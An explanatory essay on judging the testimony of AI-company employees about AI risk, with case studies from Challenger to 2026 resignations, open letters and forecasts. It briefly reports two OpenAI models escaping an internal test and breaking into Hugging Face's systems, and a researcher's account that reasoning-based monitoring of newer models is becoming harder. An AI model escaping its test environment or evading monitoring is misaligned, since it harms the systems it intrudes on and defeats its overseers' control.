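Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, after about ten years there. He had worked on neural networks since the 1970s, mostly at universities, and would have been a leading expert on them even if he had never worked for a company. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google. He revealed no secrets and said Google had acted very responsibly.

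One of Hinton's main arguments relied on public knowledge. Thousands of copies of a model can each learn from different data and then pool the changes to their internal numbers, so every copy gains what all of them have learned. People have to pass on knowledge slowly, by speaking and writing. Hardly anyone is better placed than Hinton to make this comparison. It is a good reason to think machines could come to know far more than any person, but it is little help in judging whether they would turn against people or whether governments would stop them.

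A person described as "formerly of Google" may have talked to an unreleased chatbot, managed a technology business, helped to invent AI, or done none of these, since most of Google's staff do not work on AI. The same is true of other companies. Ramez Naam's 13 years at Microsoft, for example, did not make him an AI researcher.

The most valuable advantage an employee can have is access to information the company keeps private. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an internal test and broken into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, one was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Outsiders therefore could not have tested it. Employees who train and test such models also develop tacit skill, such as a sense of which impressive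 results will turn out to be mistakes.

Inside access doesn't show employees everything a system does or can do, though. Nolan writes that Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, detected and contained it days before OpenAI, which made the models, connected the break-in to its own test. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that developers can test a model beforehand but don't truly know what it can do until a million people have used it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, transcript).

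Working at an AI company doesn't teach people how legislatures or armies behave. It doesn't seem to make their forecasts distinctive either, since industry staff on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel made much the same predictions as the other groups of experts.

### The space shuttle estimates

People in the same organisation can disagree widely about the risk of the same machine. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, described estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew that ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and managers at NASA, the American space agency, gave the very low ones. If the chance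 had been 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The range safety officer had used the failure rate of earlier rockets, which was 121 in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman adjusted for the higher failure rate of new designs and for special care with parts and inspection. He thought solid-fuel rockets like the shuttle's boosters might get below 1 failure in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that the earlier rockets had carried no crew, and wrote that with people on board the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

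NASA officials also treated near misses as evidence of safety. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters, in one case to a third of their radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. But the engineers had designed the seals not to erode at all. Feynman compared this to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge would be unsafe even though it hadn't collapsed.

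The engineers did not all agree with one another. These were the estimates for a failure of the shuttle's main engines:

| Who estimated | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Rocketdyne's engineers presumably knew the engine best, but they were much more optimistic than the other engineers. Feynman made his own rough estimate from the record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, though only three times in the second half. He guessed that at least one more surprise would come in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so the chance per engine per mission was

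500 ÷ 250,000 = 1 in 500

and this left out the faults that engineers knew about and had not yet fixed.

Feynman offered two possible explanations for the NASA managers' figure. They may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success so that it would keep funding the agency, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they hardly communicated with their engineers. Either explanation would have given a reader outside NASA reason to discount the figure.

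Feynman interviewed engineers after the accident, so hindsight may have made some of them gloomier. The later flights are a fairer test. NASA improved the shuttle and flew it 110 more times, losing Columbia in 2003. The chance of at least one loss in 110 flights is

If the risk is 1 in 100: 1 − 0.99¹¹⁰ ≈ 67%

If it is 1 in 100,000: 1 − 0.99999¹¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

The pessimistic shuttle engineers' risk estimates were far closer to the truth than those of NASA's managers, but the engineers had thousands of rocket flights and hours of engine tests to learn from. Nobody at an AI company has comparable data on AI catastrophes. The shuttle is therefore a strong reason to distrust a reassuring risk estimate from management, but only a weak reason to trust an alarming one from an AI engineer. The incentives also differ, because NASA's managers needed the shuttle to look safe, while AI executives need their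 products to look safe enough to sell and powerful enough to attract investors. Some sceptics therefore treat the companies' warnings as advertising.

### The costs and rewards of speaking out

Technology companies pay many employees partly in equity. An employee whose savings depend on the company's value has a reason to keep quiet about its faults, and perhaps to avoid noticing them.

When Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, the company asked departing staff to sign a promise never to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, though his equity was worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his family's wealth. After Vox reported the terms the next month, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's equity and released most former employees from the promise. Until then, outsiders could not tell whether former employees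 who said nothing were content or were worried but had signed.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter complaining that confidentiality terms stopped them from raising concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues", as quoted by The Hill. Six of the 13 stayed anonymous. They asked AI companies not to forbid criticism about risks.

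Giving up money is good evidence that a person is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. People who resign publicly can also gain from it, through publicity, book contracts or jobs at organisations that share their views. They are not a random sample of their colleagues either. Nikitas (2026), in *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»*, an article in the Greek edition of HuffPost, covers ten scientists who resigned and warned about AI, but no such article lists the people who considered the same evidence and stayed.

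Some invented numbers show how little a count of resignations reveals. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees:

If 1% are alarmed and half of those resign publicly: 3,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 15

If 10% are alarmed and one in twenty of those resigns publicly: 3,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 15

Newspapers would report 15 resignations in both cases, even though alarm is ten times as common in the second. An anonymous survey of all staff would distinguish the two cases.

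Public criticism can be useful even when it poorly reflects what most employees think. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* (Wiblin) that companies respond to it partly because they fear losing talented staff. OpenAI's retreat over its exit papers fits his argument well. Wiblin wants more such pressure, so he is not neutral about how well it works.

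### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, staff at the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It said the world lacked the tools to slow AI development deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. The signatories were mainly concerned about AI that designs its own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. They did not call for a slowdown yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option to pause later rather than a pause now.

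The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the number of signatories at launch, and the total soon passed 1,200. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list as *Pacing the Frontier*, which shows 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from smaller companies. They include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and many safety researchers, but also a recruiter, a content producer and several people in sales. The support of these non-technical staff shows how widely the concern had spread, but adds nothing to the technical case. Another 267 signatories were anonymous, so readers cannot tell what they do.

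Nearly half of the 1,134 signatories worked for one company, so they were not all independent witnesses. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, as the blogger Zvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Signing a statement that one's employer has endorsed takes less courage than signing the 2024 letter did. By Goldman's reasoning, a signature should not change a reader's view at all if the employee would have signed whatever the evidence.

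Yet 70 people attached comments, and their disagreements show that many had thought for themselves. Michael Tontchev of Meta expected superhuman AI within three to ten years and did not think the means of controlling it would be ready. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that slowing AI down could do more harm than good if governments handled it badly, and signed because he wanted someone to plan it properly. They agreed that it would be useful to have the option to slow AI, but a headline that "AI insiders" want to slow it hides their differences.

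The statement is more persuasive as testimony about competition. Staff at rival companies wrote that each company feels unable to slow down alone, which they can observe directly at work. It is less clear what their employers would accept in practice, since a company gives up very little by asking for new tools. Wiblin describes a leaked draft of a federal law that Anthropic had been promoting. The draft would let the government stop a model's training only if it persuaded a court that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work, and each order would expire after 45 days. A company can sincerely want the government to have this power and still want it to be hard to use, but the statements its executives sign are best read alongside the legislation its lobbyists draft.

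### Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger

Jacob Coxon, one of the July signatories, announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He was 27 and had worked for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts within days.

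The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) refers to what Jacob Coxon saw in "3 years of working at the lab", but he had been at Anthropic for four months and had spent the rest of the three years at OpenAI. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios that staff had to stay six months before they owned any of their shares, so he left with none. This makes it unlikely that he was trying to raise Anthropic's value. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared what companies would do as the race grew more intense.

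The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He estimated the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at above 10% (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one.

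The two men made several kinds of claim, and their jobs support some much better than others.

| Claim | Kind | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety | Fact inside the company | Other staff, internal records |
| Senior people express more fear in private than in public (Coxon) | Fact inside the company | A confidential survey |
| Anthropic has no plan yet for superintelligence (Hubinger) | Mostly a fact inside the company | An outside review of its plans |
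| Companies under pressure to race have to cut corners (Coxon) | Prediction about institutions | The companies' later conduct |
| AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years (Hubinger) | Forecast | Nothing, until it is too late |

Hubinger's statement about the missing plan deserves the most weight. He runs the work he was describing, and his employer would presumably have preferred a more comforting account. But the statement was not simply against his interests, since Anthropic presents itself as the candid and careful company. His 10% estimate of the chance of extinction is an informed opinion, but he has no more practice at making such estimates than anyone else.

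Coxon's report that he had seen no compromise is limited evidence that none occurred, because someone who has been at a company for four months could easily miss one. His claim about private fears came from three years of conversations. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes him as saying that executives soften their language in the press "to sound sensible". If this is true, readers who discount public warnings as marketing may be underestimating how worried executives are. But he did not name anyone, and his friends at work may have been more worried than the average employee.

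### The OpenAI dismissals and other departures

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's account, reports that the company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the designs of its models. Security staff asked to see their phones and found that some of the three had set their messages to that person to disappear. OpenAI said that they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The three said they had never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

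Readers cannot settle this dispute from outside, even with expertise in AI. They would need to see the rules, the messages and how OpenAI had treated other staff who did the same things. Each side also has an interest in having its version believed.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in a published letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that their dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak or to work with outside experts. Dent (2026) also reported this effect in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Since the three no longer work at OpenAI, they must be relying partly on what colleagues tell them. The letter also includes more direct testimony from Korbak, who wrote that he had investigated why it was becoming harder to monitor OpenAI's newest models, the Astra generation, by reading the reasoning they write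 before answering. This is a specific claim about a safety method from someone who worked on it, and other researchers with access could confirm or deny it.

AI companies have begun to give some outsiders access similar to that of employees. Anthropic has agreed to give staff from METR, a non-profit, "employee-like access" to its offices and systems, though not to the designs of its models. OpenAI ran a trial with METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research. These outsiders can see much of what employees see without owning shares in the company or needing a promotion from it. They still depend on the company's permission, and METR said that OpenAI had removed some findings from what METR could share.

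Two researchers also left Google DeepMind over its work for the American military, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*. Both had signed the July statement, but their reasons for leaving had little to do with superintelligence. Sofia Liguori said the military work made her ashamed to work at Google. That is a moral judgement, and her three years as an engineer there don't make it more or less correct. Andreas Kirsch doubted whether Google could monitor how the armed forces used its systems in classified settings. His experience at Google is relevant to that concern because it raises a factual question about the company. A newspaper that described both as "AI experts warning of danger" would obscure the fact that experience at Google supports only Kirsch's credibility on the point he raised.

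### Insiders' forecasts

At the same event in March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of "the code" in three to six months (June to September 2025), and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. Fortune (2026) judged in January that the 90% forecast was largely true of Anthropic but not of code in general, since AI was writing about 20% to 40% of the code in most other businesses. Its evidence about Anthropic covered only one product, almost all of which Claude had written. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. By that measure, the 90% forecast had still not clearly come true at Amodei's own company eight months after September 2025.

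A reader who had dismissed Amodei's forecast entirely would also have done badly. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) describes a calendar reminder set a year earlier, on the suspicion that the forecast would turn out to be laughable. It says instead that AI might well be writing 90% of new lines of code, though this is a guess. Amodei was right about the direction and roughly right about what the technology could do. He was wrong about how soon other companies would use it. That depends on how organisations behave, and running an AI company gives him less of an advantage in judging that.

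Hinton made a similar mistake while he was at Google. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did. AI became very good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ radiologists, who do much more than read scans. Hinton later conceded that he had spoken too broadly and been wrong about the timing.

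In January 2026, Amodei said that models might be six to twelve months from doing everything software engineers do, from start to finish (Haider, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Predicts AI Models Will Replace Software Engineers In 6-12 Months*). This forecast is hard to prove wrong because he said "might" and gave no probability. His larger claim from 2025 will be a better test of his calibration, because he said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years.

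The heads of AI companies have an interest in predicting fast progress because such predictions attract investors, so their admissions of slow progress are more informative. In July 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had advanced more slowly than he expected. Less senior researchers have often underestimated the pace of progress. Stephanie Chan, a Google scientist with ten years in the field, wrote beneath Zuckerberg's statement that progress kept being faster than she expected, however often she changed her predictions. An unbiased forecaster would be surprised by slow progress about as often as by fast progress. Matthew Rahtz, who had tested AI capabilities at Google for three years, also called the recent pace a shock.

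### Questions to ask about someone introduced by their employer

- What did the person work on, and when did they leave? Someone who left an AI company in 2018 has never seen a modern language model from the inside.
- Are they reporting something they saw, or predicting something? An employee may be the only available witness to a failed safety test and still be an ordinary guesser about 2035.
- Could they have said the opposite? If a contract, unsold shares or a hope of promotion made one answer expensive, the cheaper answer is weak evidence.
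- Has anyone else with the same access confirmed it, preferably someone at a rival company or an outside tester?
- What do the colleagues who said nothing think? If nobody has asked them, ten resignations cannot stand for a whole company.
- Have they made a dated forecast that has come due, and was it about what the technology could do or about how people would use it?
- Would the claim still be worth reading if the article left out the company's name?
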